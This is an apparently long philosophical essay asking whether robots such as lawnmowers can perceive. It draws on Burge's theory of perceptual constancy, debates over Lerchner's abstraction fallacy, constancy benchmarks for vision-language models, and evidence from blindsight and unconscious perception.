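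The critic might reply that the engineers still decided that getting stuck counts as a failure, so everything the mower learned depends on their purpose. But the bird didn't decide that being sick was bad either. That came from natural selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded from comparisons like this that human meaning is no more original than a robot's, because evolution plays roughly the same role for us as engineers do for the robot. Even if the critic rejects that conclusion, she has to explain why a purpose that came from outside is an obstacle for the mower but not for the bird. She might say that sickness matters to the bird in a way that mud can't matter to the mower, but then her argument depends on the needs of living things and no longer on who supplied the meaning.

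It is also strange to make so much depend on history. If a factory fault gave a new mower exactly the settings that the other one learned, the two mowers would steer around the same patches for the same physical reasons, but only one would have a state with the function of indicating mud. Philosophers raise the same problem with a person. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a woman, the copy would have no evolutionary history and would have learned nothing, yet it is hard to believe that she couldn't see. Dilworth's definition avoids this result because it doesn't depend on history.

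Other critics think these theories are too permissive. In a doctoral thesis on attributing minds to non-human agents, Aguilera argues that the criteria proposed by Dretske, Burge and others lead to absurd results, and that insects and other agents can compute without having minds. Someone who agrees could accept that the mower's mud state has a function of its own and still deny that the mower perceives mud.

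### The abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) takes the argument that meaning comes from people and applies it to computation itself. He argues that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he doesn't present the argument as his employer's view, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

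In Lerchner's account, a chip contains only continuously changing voltages. It computes something only once someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, has decided which ranges of voltage count as which symbols. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which. He argues that only someone who already has experiences can make this decision, so computation can't produce experience.

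In Lerchner's view, a robot's sensors don't change this. They turn physical forces into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers. The control program works on the numbers, and the motors turn its results back into force. The program therefore handles only symbols that people have defined. Some robots use a neural network that goes directly from camera data to motor commands, with no readable symbols in between, but Lerchner points out that the chip running it still uses a number format that people devised. He calls the idea that sensors could make the program conscious the transduction fallacy, and compares it to connecting a weather model to live instruments and expecting it to become the atmosphere.

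The comparison works better for experience than for perception. A woman can perceive a storm without becoming one. If anything in the example resembles watching a storm, it is the connected model receiving live data about it. Lerchner grants that a body with sensors can link a robot's symbols to things outside it, but he denies that the link gives the robot any experienced meaning. A defender of robot perception could accept nearly all of this, because that link is much of what she was asking for.

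Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, challenge the argument about the mapmaker. They agree that labels depend on an observer, but they deny that a machine's causal organization does. An engineer may call a transistor's high voltage "1", but the label doesn't make the next transistor switch. The melody example considers only a single series of voltages, whereas a real mechanism would also respond in particular ways if something interfered with it. Ma and Kanai therefore propose two requirements for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. It must stay the same when someone relabels the system's variables, as a triangle's angles stay the same when the axes of the graph are swapped. It must also be reflected in how the system would respond to interventions.

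The mower's response to the wire meets both requirements. This response depends on the signal in the coil, regardless of how anyone describes the mower. The mower will turn in the same place whether we call the positive spike "inside", "1" or anything else, but if we swap the connections at the charging station, it will stop in the middle of the lawn.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner and trace his argument about sensors back to Searle's answer to the robot reply. They object to the view that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms. They argue that two different machines performing the same computation share an abstract type, and that someone still has to decide which machines belong to that type. But every classification requires such a decision, and the physical process doesn't depend on it, just as water flows downhill regardless of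 what people count as a river.

Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument in this exchange, but they defend a limited claim. They present their requirements as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, and they don't claim that any machine is conscious. Causal organization also doesn't amount to meaning. The mower with swapped connections has a definite causal organization, but we can't call its message false without knowing what the manufacturer intended.

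A critic who wants to do more than deny that robots have experience therefore needs the claim about meaning. She has to argue that perceiving something requires a state that is about that thing and can be wrong about it, and that a robot's states meet this condition only by standards that people set. The wire-guided mower strongly supports her argument, at least with respect to its messages. To extend the argument to the mower that learned to avoid mud, she would have to show that its mistakes are also mistakes only by the engineers' standards.

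## What separates perceiving a thing from registering a signal?

Critics say that a robot's states mean nothing on their own, while defenders say that some states are about things and can be wrong about them. Both need a way to tell when a state meets that description. Tyler Burge offered one in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), which he took from the science of vision. It depends on whether a system's response to a thing stays the same when the signal from that thing changes, which is fairly easy to test on a machine.

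### Burge's distinction

Burge distinguishes sensory registration, such as an amoeba's response to light, from perception, such as a woman's seeing a plate. He accepts that the anatomy of the amoeba and the woman differs only by degrees, but he thinks the two cases need different kinds of explanation. To explain the amoeba's response, a biologist needs only the light that reaches its surface and what the amoeba then does. If the woman's plate is tilted, its image on her retina is an ellipse, yet she sees a round plate. Burge thinks a psychologist explaining this has to say that her visual state is accurate if the plate is round and inaccurate if it isn't.

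One could invent accuracy conditions for any sensor, for example that a thermostat's state is accurate when the room is below 18°C. According to Begby's review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge considers such conditions "trivial" because they don't help explain the state. The temperature at the sensor and the way the device works already explain why the furnace comes on.

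In Burge's account, a perceptual state picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, such as being round. This takes no words or concepts, so a dog can see a plate as round. Vision attributes only a few properties, such as shape, color and brightness. Burge thinks representing something as a piano or a teacup requires abilities beyond perception proper. For a robot mower with a camera, the label "hedgehog" may therefore matter less than getting the animal's size and shape right.

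Perceptual states also belong to the whole individual. The processes that lead from the retinal image to seeing a plate are automatic, and the woman does not carry them out or know about them. But she is the one who sees the plate, and she can use what she sees in things the whole animal does, such as eating or finding her way.

Burge disagrees with Dretske and Millikan about where accuracy comes from. Suppose a rabbit runs from every passing shadow. Most shadows are harmless, but running takes little effort and keeps the rabbit fit, so the false alarms may even help it survive. Burge concludes that being accurate is different from being useful. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done." He also differs here from Dilworth, who holds that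 perceiving a thing is becoming ready to act toward it. The rabbit example doesn't refute Millikan, though, because she can also call a false alarm a mistake.

### The same person at two distances

Researchers once thought that certain cells in a frog's retina, nicknamed "bug detectors", made the frog feed whenever a small dark spot moved across the retina. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote the philosopher Peter Schulte on later experiments, which found that frogs usually ignore a small spot from a large, distant object but respond to a large spot from a small, nearby one. Their response depends on the size of the object, not just the size of the spot.

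This is an example of perceptual constancy, the ability to represent a thing or a property as the same despite large changes in the signal it produces. Burge thinks constancies distinguish perception from registration. According to Begby, he calls them "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. Adams and Maher quote a stronger statement from the same page of his book, that constancies are both necessary and sufficient.

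Constancy is an achievement because a signal at the sensor is compatible with many different causes. Consider a man 1.8 m tall, seen from about the height of his waist. At a distance of 3 m he takes up an angle of about 33 degrees, and at 6 m only about 17 degrees. The angle alone doesn't reveal his height, since a child 0.9 m tall also takes up 17 degrees at 3 m. But a system that has an estimate of the distance as well can work it out:

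height = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

This gives about 1.8 m both times, so a system that uses it has size constancy for the man. The system can also make a new kind of mistake, getting the man's height wrong even though its sensor has measured the angle correctly. For example, if it takes the man at 3 m to be 6 m away, it will report that he is 3.6 m tall.

Burge thinks a visual system achieves this by following what he calls formation principles, regular ways of getting from a signal to its most likely cause. The system doesn't have to do trigonometry. These principles work because some causes are much more common than others. Tables rarely change shape, for example, so a changing image of a table usually means that the viewer is moving. The same principles produce illusions when the real cause is an unlikely one. An Ames room is slanted but built to look rectangular through a peephole,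 so a person in the far corner seems to be as close as a person in the near corner, and therefore looks tiny.

### White paper in dim light

Surface lightness works in a similar way. The amount of light a surface reflects is the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the fraction it reflects. White paper with a reflectance of 0.9 under 100 units of light reflects 90 units. Black cloth with a reflectance of 0.05 under 2,000 units, perhaps in direct sun, reflects 100. A light meter therefore gives a higher reading for the black cloth than for the white paper.

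To rank the paper and the cloth correctly, a system has to separate the effect of the surface from the effect of the lighting. If it estimates the light falling on each, it can divide 90 by 100 to get 0.9 for the paper, and 100 by 2,000 to get 0.05 for the cloth. One computational theory bases this estimate on the assumption that the brightest surface in a scene is white. If the same white paper lay next to the cloth in the sun, it would reflect 1,800 units, and the system could work out that the cloth is very dark. But if the cloth were alone in view, the system would call it white.

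The light meter can't make this mistake. It reads 100 for any surface that sends back 100 units, and that reading is right as long as the meter works, even if the person using it wrongly concludes that the cloth is lighter than the paper.

### The wire, the bumper and the camera

By Burge's standard, a mower with a simple controller only registers the boundary wire. The controller needs only the sign of the coil's voltage, which is already in the signal, so it doesn't have to choose between possible causes. The field at the coil and the rule in the software explain why the mower turns, and saying that the mower accurately represented the edge of the lawn would add nothing to that explanation.

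A controller that uses the timing of the pulses is a slightly harder case, because it can output "inside" for opposite voltages at different times. This resembles constancy, since the output stays the same while the signal changes. But the controller only checks whether the voltage fits a timetable, so the timetable and the voltage completely explain its outputs, without any mention of a lawn or an edge.

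The bumper also only registers a signal, since it responds the same way to a tree trunk and a garden chair. Suppose an engineer replaced the switch with a force sensor. A light chair hit at full speed might give the same reading as a heavy chair hit slowly. If the mower took its own speed into account and responded to the two chairs differently, it would have the beginnings of a constancy for weight. So touch can be a candidate for perception in Burge's sense.

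A camera with depth estimation does much better. Some systems estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras, and others use software that has learned to estimate it from a single image. Either way, the machine can calculate the man's height from the distance and the angle, and get 1.8 m at both 3 m and 6 m.

Suppose a mower uses this calculation to keep farther away from anyone under 1.2 m, because children are less predictable. It will treat the child at 3 m differently from the man at 6 m, although both take up 17 degrees of its view. If it learned to judge distance from pictures of flat ground, it might misjudge the distance on a slope and take the man for a child. It would then be wrong about the man even though its camera was working properly.

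Dilworth's definition couldn't settle whether the wire-guided mower perceives the wire or its field. Constancy helps with this kind of problem. The camera mower's response corresponds to the man's height even as the angle, the image and the camera's signals change, which is a good reason to say that it responds to the man rather than to the image or the signals.

Burge might still refuse to call this perception. It is hard to find a clear statement from him about whether a robot could perceive. His remark about thermostats concerns a device without constancy, and in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez he mentions computers only to credit them with speeding up the scientific study of perception. Adams and Maher say that, in Burge's view, any sensory state must have a biologically evolved function of indicating something in the environment. If so, the camera mower would not count as perceiving,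 however good its size constancy is. A defender of robots could keep the constancy test and drop this requirement, but would then be using only part of Burge's theory.

### Is constancy enough?

Some devices have a form of constancy and seem to perceive nothing. Foresters use an instrument that calculates a tree's height from its distance and the angle it takes up, and the result is roughly the same from different places. A phone camera corrects colors for the lighting, so a white shirt looks white under a yellowish lamp. Burge could reply that these devices aren't individuals that use the results in activities of their own. That seems right, but then the requirement about whole individuals excludes them, rather than a lack of constancy, and that requirement is harder to apply to a machine than a test for constancy.

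Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms aren't enough for perception, even in animals. They point to shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped too far. Shivering can be wrong, since a mammal might shiver without any drop, but Burge wouldn't say that it represents anything. Adams and Maher think the main difference is that a constancy mechanism indicates something farther away, such as the shape of a table, and they see no reason why distance should turn indication into representation.

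Burge's best answer is that the important part is giving the same response to very different signals, not distance. A constancy mechanism does this, and shivering doesn't obviously do so. Adams and Maher reply that a sphere has the same outline from every direction, so if variation were essential, we would perceive cubes but not spheres. They admit that this isn't decisive, and it is a weak reply, because a sphere's image still changes size as the viewer approaches, and we use the same ability to perceive both cubes and spheres.

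Adams and Maher's other argument is stronger. They think that a system really represents something only if it can change its own behavior in response to its inaccuracies, and a constancy mechanism can't. They compare a window that should be shut, which someone else has to shut, with Nat, who can shut his own mouth when he tells himself he should. Constancy mechanisms make regular errors, which psychologists call under-constancy. To a driver, the dashes between lanes seem to grow from about 1 m to about 3 m as the car approaches. The driver can learn how long the dashes really are, but her size constancy doesn't correct itself.

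A mower with a fixed formula for height is like the window, because only an engineer can correct it. But engineers could also build a mower that detected when it bumped into things sooner than it had predicted from its camera, and adjusted its distance estimates until its predictions matched the collisions. It would then be responding to its own inaccuracies about distance. Adams and Maher might want more. Their example of a promising case is vervet monkeys, which may train their young to give alarm calls only for real predators. Still, a standard of self-correction might favor some robots over some animals. A frog that kept snapping at the wrong things and never adjusted would fail the standard, but it would be odd to conclude that the frog had never seen a fly.

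Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, argues that Burge hasn't established the distinction between perception and mere sensation. One of her reasons is that constancy may sometimes be possible without any step from the signal to its cause. White paper reflects 18 times as much light as black cloth beside it, whether the light on them is 100 units or 2,000. This ratio is a property of the light at the sensor, so a device that responds to it gives a constant response but may only be registering a more complicated signal.

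The ratio shows only that one surface reflects 18 times as much as the other, not how much either reflects. A light gray surface with a reflectance of 0.72 next to a surface with 0.04 also gives 18. The ratio also doesn't help when the two surfaces are under different lights, as in the original example, where the paper sends back less light than the cloth. To get that case right, a system must assume something about the lighting, and the assumption can be false. Olin's objection is therefore strongest against simple constancies, such as the one in the mower's pulse timing.

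Constancy may not be necessary for perception either. Begby objects that Burge's arguments rely too heavily on vision. When a woman smells smoke, she seems to perceive something in the house, even if she can't tell a small fire nearby from a large one farther away. Burge could say that she only registered the smoke and then inferred a fire, but many people would find that surprising. So a robot's failing the test is weaker evidence than its passing. If Burge's conjecture is false, the bumper's lack of constancy doesn't show that a mower can't perceive a tree by touching it.

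### Testing vision-language models

Researchers have started to test constancy in vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text and answer in words. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on a set of questions called ConstancyBench. Most of the questions use photographs or videos, and some come from classic psychology experiments. The models had to judge, for example, whether an object's color had changed or only the lighting. The paper describes the set as 236 experiments but also gives the number as 253.

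Models averaged 72% accuracy on shape, 59% on color and 58% on size. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 91% overall. GPT-4o got 84%, and some small models got less than 20%. Larger models usually did better, especially on size, with accuracy rising by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Sun and colleagues suspect that the shape questions were easier because models could use simple geometric shortcuts.

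ConstancyBench has no human baseline, but its questions come from a larger benchmark that does. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that people scored 90.7% on the larger benchmark's perceptual constancy questions, compared with 87.8% for o1 and 81.2% for GPT-4o. The two sets of questions may not be identical, so o1's 91% on ConstancyBench doesn't show that it did better than people.

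These models are now old, and the newer results are about a different kind of constancy. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested whether people and 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could recognize a material when the lighting or the object's shape changed. In the simplest task, they saw a computer-generated object and chose which of two others had the same material. People were right 80.2% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 77.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but clearly worse when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%).

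People's constancy was also far from perfect. When two objects had the same surface properties and differed only in lighting, people said that one looked glossier 63% of the time. The model was similar in this respect, but it was more likely than people to classify two different materials as the same after answering that they differed in both gloss and how metallic they looked. This happened in 39.5% of such cases for the model, compared with 14% for people. The benchmark didn't include proprietary models such as GPT or Claude.

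### Answering a question about a picture

A model might score well because it has constancy or because it has seen many similar questions. Li and colleagues tested this by altering 45 images from their larger benchmark to reverse the correct answers. One question is about a bridge that seems to get narrower in the distance. A model that has learned to answer "it only looks narrower" will be right about an ordinary bridge but wrong about one that really narrows. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original images and worse than chance on the altered ones.

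Models show the same weakness with optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the physically correct answer to a classic illusion but repeat that answer when researchers reverse the features that cause the illusion, a change people readily see. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes this kind of error partly to training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion really is one.

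Even a correct answer to an altered picture might not show constancy in Burge's sense, because he means something automatic that happens before any reasoning. An architect who works out a building's height from a photograph, using a ruler and a known door height, is reasoning. Li and colleagues found that models that reason step by step did somewhat better on the constancy questions than similar models that don't, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may come from the kind of reasoning that Burge excludes.

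A photograph also leaves out the viewer's position. When a woman walks toward a man, his image grows because she is moving, and her size constancy helps her judge when to stop. A model that answers a question about a photograph of the man has no position relative to him, and nothing it does next depends on his size. Sun and colleagues leave tests with mobile machines to future work.

An engineer could test in a garden whether a camera-guided mower responds to people's height or only to how large they appear. She could place a 1.8 m mannequin 6 m from the mower and a 0.9 m mannequin 3 m away, so that both took up the same angle in the camera's view, and then measure how much room the mower gave each one. She should vary the distances and lighting, and include mannequins of unusually tall children and short adults in case the mower was relying on faces or clothes. If the mower kept the right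 distance each time, its movements would show that it was responding to the mannequins' height. A language model would not show this by correctly explaining why distant people look smaller.

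## Can there be perception without experience?

A camera mower could pass the mannequin test without experiencing anything. The conclusion that it therefore doesn't perceive the mannequins depends on the premise that whatever perceives also has experience. This premise is easiest to test on people, who can say what they experience. If people sometimes perceive things without experiencing them, the premise is false, and a robot's lack of experience doesn't by itself show that it fails to perceive.

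### Guessing in a blind field

The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Damage to it on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a patient, DB, who had this damage on the right and said that he saw nothing on the left. They asked him to guess where a light had flashed on that side. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he moved his eyes only roughly to the right place but pointed to it much more accurately, especially when the light was large. He also scored well above chance when guessing whether he had been shown an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line. Weiskrantz called this blindsight.

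The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), quotes him as saying that he has lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts." In one experiment, researchers showed GY fainter stimuli on his good side, so that he could discriminate them equally well on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side, according to Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*

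Another patient, TN, didn't have to guess. Two strokes had destroyed his visual cortex on both sides, leaving him clinically blind across his whole visual field. De Gelder and colleagues filmed him walking down a long corridor with barriers in it (*Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, 2008). According to Hanover College's account, they had told him the corridor was empty and he wouldn't need his cane, and someone walked behind him in case he stumbled. He stepped around a box and a tripod, and afterwards he didn't know what he had avoided. He is extremely unlikely to have used echoes, because the experiment was silent, according to CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly*.

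Most researchers think that blindsight patients respond to things they don't experience at all. Burge agrees, and he calls what these patients do perception.

### A cautious habit of answering

Phillips thinks patients like GY do have visual experience on their blind side, but that it is so weak and so unlike ordinary vision that they don't acknowledge it when asked whether they saw anything. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analyzing such answers, shows how this could happen.

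Suppose a woman with healthy eyes watches a screen for 200 trials. A very dim light appears on 100 of them, and after each trial she says whether she saw it. She says "yes" on 30 of the trials with a light (30% hits) and on 2 of the trials without one (2% false alarms). The theory assumes that her visual system produces some response on every trial, even when the screen is blank, and that the light makes this response stronger on average. She says "yes" when the response passes a threshold, her criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average response with the light and the average response without it, in standard deviations:

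d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Since z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, her d′ is about 1.5. Her criterion, c, is minus the average of the same two numbers, or about 1.3. A person who favored neither "yes" nor "no" would have a criterion of 0, so hers is strict.

Now suppose that the light appears in one of two intervals and she has to say which. She no longer needs a criterion, because she can pick whichever interval produced the stronger response. The difference between two noisy responses varies √2 times as much as a single response does, so the theory predicts:

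proportion correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion, here about 86%. A woman who failed to report 70 of the 100 lights should therefore choose the right interval 86% of the time, even if she perceives nothing unconsciously. One weak signal, of which she may be faintly aware, explains both her missed reports and her correct choices.

GY's criterion is even stricter. Azzopardi and Cowey measured it with yes-no questions in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, and Phillips gives the result as about 2. If the woman had that criterion and her sensitivity stayed the same, she would report only about 11% of the lights, with hardly any false alarms, but would still get 86% in the forced choice.

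GY's reports also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers flashed a bright spot at different places and asked whether he saw it, he said no almost everywhere on his blind side. When they asked whether he was "aware" of it instead, he reported awareness across practically his whole visual field. This challenges the view that he experiences nothing on his blind side, though he may have learned to tell that something has happened in some other way, such as by noticing that his eyes have moved.

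Phillips also answers the figures of 43% and 3% by arguing that equal performance doesn't mean equal vision. A color-blind driver can identify a stop light by its position, and a driver who can't recognize shapes can identify it by its color, but the light looks different to each of them. If GY's experiences on the two sides are just as different, he could easily be more reluctant to call one of them seeing.

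One experiment seemed to avoid the problem by asking GY where a striped patch had not appeared. At high contrast on his blind side, he wrongly chose the patch's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). The experimenters concluded that he couldn't have been conscious of the patch, because he would then have avoided choosing its location. Phillips replies that GY may have chosen the side with the stronger signal, as usual, unless he was sure he had seen the patch. If his criterion for being sure was strict, he would rarely have met it and would have made these errors.

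### Still and moving targets

If caution were the whole explanation, GY should be equally sensitive in both kinds of test once the √2 is taken into account. Azzopardi and Cowey checked this in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). With still targets, GY was significantly more sensitive in the forced choice than his yes-no answers predicted, whereas people with normal vision were not. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. In the forced choice, GY seems to have used information that was unavailable to him when he had to say whether anything was there. But with moving targets, Azzopardi and Cowey found no such gap, so caution could explain his answers.

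Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed an explanation for the gap, and Phillips adopts it. Suppose the woman's criterion varied from trial to trial about as much as her visual responses do. Her yes-no answers would be less consistent, so her d′ would appear to be about 1.1 instead of 1.5, and the formula would predict 78% correct in the forced choice. She would still get 86%, because she doesn't use her criterion in the forced choice. She would seem to have additional, unconscious information, when she only had an unsteady standard for saying "yes". The sequence of GY's answers fits this explanation.

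Michel and Lau accept that GY's criterion may drift but ask why it would drift only for still targets. GY sometimes reports experiencing movement on his blind side, and they suggest that these experiences help him set his criterion. With still targets he has no such experience, so his criterion drifts. If they are right, the drift results from missing experience and can't be used to explain away the missing experience. Phillips could say instead that GY has more memories of blind-side movement to compare new cases with. Michel and Lau find this plausible but point out that nobody has shown blindsight patients use their blind side in everyday life.

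They also distinguish a criterion for answering from a criterion for experiencing. Brain cells that respond to elephants are sometimes active when there is no elephant, yet people don't go through the day with faint experiences of elephants. A signal may have to reach a certain strength before there is any experience. If brain damage left GY's signals below that level, his many "no" answers would be accurate reports, not excessive caution. Signal detection theory can't be used to decide between these possibilities from his answers alone, because its formulas are the same whether a weak signal is conscious or not. For the same reason, the example of the woman and the dim light shows that her answers can be explained without unconscious perception, but not that she had a faint experience of every light.

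Betting provides some further evidence. GY was as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side as for the good side, so he wasn't simply more cautious about the blind side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well there. If he had weak experiences that were stronger on some trials than on others, he should have been able to bet more on the stronger ones, yet he had not learned to do so despite years of living with the condition and taking part in experiments. On the other hand, a betting study that Lau himself ran with Peters found no unconscious perception in people with ordinary vision. Phillips points out that the participants could bet better than chance as soon as they could discriminate better than chance.

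Another dispute is whether matching performance is a sensible way to isolate consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, compares it to studying the advantages of being tall while controlling for the length of people's bones. If being conscious of something just is having a strong signal from it, controlling for signal strength leaves no difference in consciousness to study. Michel and Lau answer that blindsight shows signal strength and consciousness can vary separately, a response Schwitzgebel considers too simple. It also wouldn't persuade Phillips, who denies that blindsight shows this.

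Michel and Lau make a good case that GY's experience is poor compared with his ability, but the argument about robots requires an example of perception with no experience at all. They acknowledge that it may be hard to establish that a patient has no awareness.

### A color that nobody detected

In experiments with healthy people, researchers can show an image so briefly, and follow it so quickly with a second image called a mask, that participants can't say better than chance whether the first image was there. Their sensitivity, which signal detection theory calls d′, is then zero, so a cautious habit of answering can't explain why they fail to report the image. If the hidden image still affects what they do next, something in them has registered it.

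Norman, Akins and Kentridge (2014) used this method to test for color constancy. Participants named the color of a mask that appeared after a hidden stimulus. The lighting in the scene changed between the two, so the stimulus matched the mask either in surface color or in the wavelengths it reflected, but not in both. Participants answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colors matched. This advantage remained even when they couldn't detect the hidden stimulus.

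Blindsight seems to lack perceptual constancy. Burge credited blindsight patients with constancies for motion, location and size, but in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips argues that the evidence is against this. The patient DB, for example, matched colored stimuli purely by wavelength. A system like his would treat the same shirt as having a new color under yellower light. By Burge's own test, it would then be registering a signal, not perceiving a shirt.

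Phillips accepts that the masking experiment probably reveals an unconscious representation of surface color, but denies that the participants perceived that color. Burge requires perception to belong to the individual, and Phillips thinks the hidden color merely prepared part of the visual system to process the next color faster. Nothing suggests that the participants could have used the hidden color to decide what to do.

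The situation is roughly reversed with blindsight. GY himself chooses an answer, so the information clearly reaches the individual, but weak experience is harder to rule out and there is little sign of constancy. TN avoided the obstacles without prompting, but a skeptic can say that a part of his brain that controls walking steered him around them, as it might adjust anyone's stride on rough ground. Neither the patients nor the masking study provides a case that is clearly unconscious, clearly involves constancy and clearly belongs to the individual.

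### Block's side of the debate

Ned Block, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thinks other experiments come close enough to showing perception without experience. He acknowledges that the best evidence that someone is unconscious of a picture would be that it has no effect on her visual system, but then she wouldn't be perceiving it either. He also thinks it is unreasonable to demand proof, since there is no scientific proof that a person reading a page is conscious of the words.

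His favorite method is continuous flash suppression. The experimenter shows one eye a colorful pattern that changes about ten times a second, and shows the other eye an ordinary picture. People often insist that they see only the pattern, and the picture can stay invisible for several seconds, much longer than a masked stimulus does.

Jiang and colleagues (2006) used this method to hide a photograph of a nude on one side of the display and scrambled pieces of nudes on the other. They then briefly showed a faint striped patch on one side and asked which way it tilted, a judgment people make more accurately where they are already paying attention. Pictures of nude men tended to repel the attention of heterosexual men. Heterosexual women showed a different pattern, and homosexual men showed one similar to theirs. The experimenters excluded anyone who reported a difference between the two sides.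 Block argues that this is perception by the individual, since a person's sexual preferences belong to her and not to part of her visual system.

Phillips replies that automatic responses can also depend on someone's preferences. For example, people's pupils widen differently when they see men and women, depending on whom they are attracted to. Block answers that even pupil responses are affected by attention and imagination, so they aren't simple reflexes. Phillips is right that a link with preferences isn't enough. A man might blush only when he meets someone he likes, but he doesn't blush on purpose. Still, people see plenty of things without doing anything on purpose, so it isn't obvious that perception by the individual has to involve deliberate action. Phillips says only that without a link to a person's agency, we lack a good reason to credit her with the perception. Block cautions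 that he knows of no other result in which unconscious perception reveals personal preferences so strongly.

Some of Block's other examples are weaker. In one study, people saw a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" under flash suppression and then read the answer, 2, aloud faster than a wrong one. The researchers had excluded participants who showed signs of having seen the sums, about 60% of the total according to Phillips. Scores on any awareness test depend partly on luck, so a few people who did glimpse the sums would probably have scored badly by chance and stayed in. The remaining group would then look less aware than it was.

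*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures set too strict a standard for counting perception as unconscious. If unconscious perception sometimes helps people guess correctly, a researcher who keeps only participants who guess at chance will exclude the clearest examples of it.

Block complains that Phillips has a different objection to each experiment, with nothing to unify them. Phillips can reasonably answer that different experiments have different flaws. He claims only that nobody has yet proved that some perception is unconscious, not that he has proved all perception is conscious.

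### From patients to robots

If Block is right, the fact that a camera mower feels nothing doesn't show that it fails to perceive a child. To perceive her, it would still need to meet whatever other conditions perception has, such as constancy, or having states with a meaning that no one assigned to them.

If Phillips is right that blindsight is weak conscious vision, these patients are not counterexamples, and perception may always involve experience. But a lack of human counterexamples is poor evidence about machines. Human vision might always come with experience because of how human brains work, just as people need aircraft to fly but birds do not. Anyone who argues that robots can't perceive because they lack experience would still have to explain what experience contributes to perception.

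The masking experiments raise a different problem. If an unconscious representation of color isn't perception because it stays within the visual system, the mower's defender has to show that the mower's estimate of a child's height belongs to the whole machine. In one respect this is easy, since the estimate changes where the whole mower goes, while the hidden color made people only 25 milliseconds faster. But Phillips has in mind an individual who can use what she perceives for various purposes, and a mower that uses height only to keep its distance has very little such flexibility.

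Even on the most favorable reading, TN's walk is limited as evidence about robots, because TN is a conscious person with one capacity impaired. As he walked, he could presumably hear his own steps and feel the floor, and he had understood what the researchers wanted him to do. We may be willing to say that he perceived the box without experiencing it partly because he experiences so much else. Someone could therefore replace the premise that every perception involves experience with a weaker one, that every perceiver has some experiences. TN, GY and everyone in the masking studies meet that condition, but a mower that has never experienced anything would not. Experiments on conscious people cannot show whether this weaker premise is true.

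## What would subjectivity add to a robot's perception?

A critic who says that every perceiver must have some experiences should explain what a robot without them lacks. A common answer is "subjectivity", but that word can mean sensing the world from a particular place with particular sensors, having a practical grasp of how sensory signals change with movement, or feeling something. A robot could have the first two without feeling anything.

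### Sensing from somewhere

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) thought each animal lives in its own surrounding world, or Umwelt, which contains only what the animal can sense and act on. His best-known example is a female tick, which cannot see or hear. She waits on a branch and drops when she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin of all mammals. If she lands on something warm, she bites and drinks any liquid that is at the right temperature. If not, she climbs back up. Her Umwelt does not include the mammal's color or shape.

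In *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, Soma and Herstad describe the Umwelt of a robotic lawnmower whose owners call it Roberto. The mower finds obstacles by bumping into them, so every solid thing in its Umwelt is the same kind of object, a "crash-object", and between collisions there are no objects. The guide wire is always in the ground, but it belongs to Roberto's Umwelt only when the mower is on its way to or from the charging station.

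In late summer, apples fell from a tree in the garden. Roberto's sensors couldn't detect them, so it drove over them until its knives jammed and it shut down. It also got stuck on a small, steep hill when the grass was wet. In both cases, someone had to help. Uexküll believed that every animal, however simple, fits its own world completely, and Soma and Herstad conclude that Roberto doesn't fit its garden in this way.

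These are informal observations of one mower, and a list of its sensors would explain the jammed knives just as well. But thinking about the Umwelt does prevent the mistake of saying that Roberto misjudged the apples. The mower had no state that could have been right or wrong about an apple.

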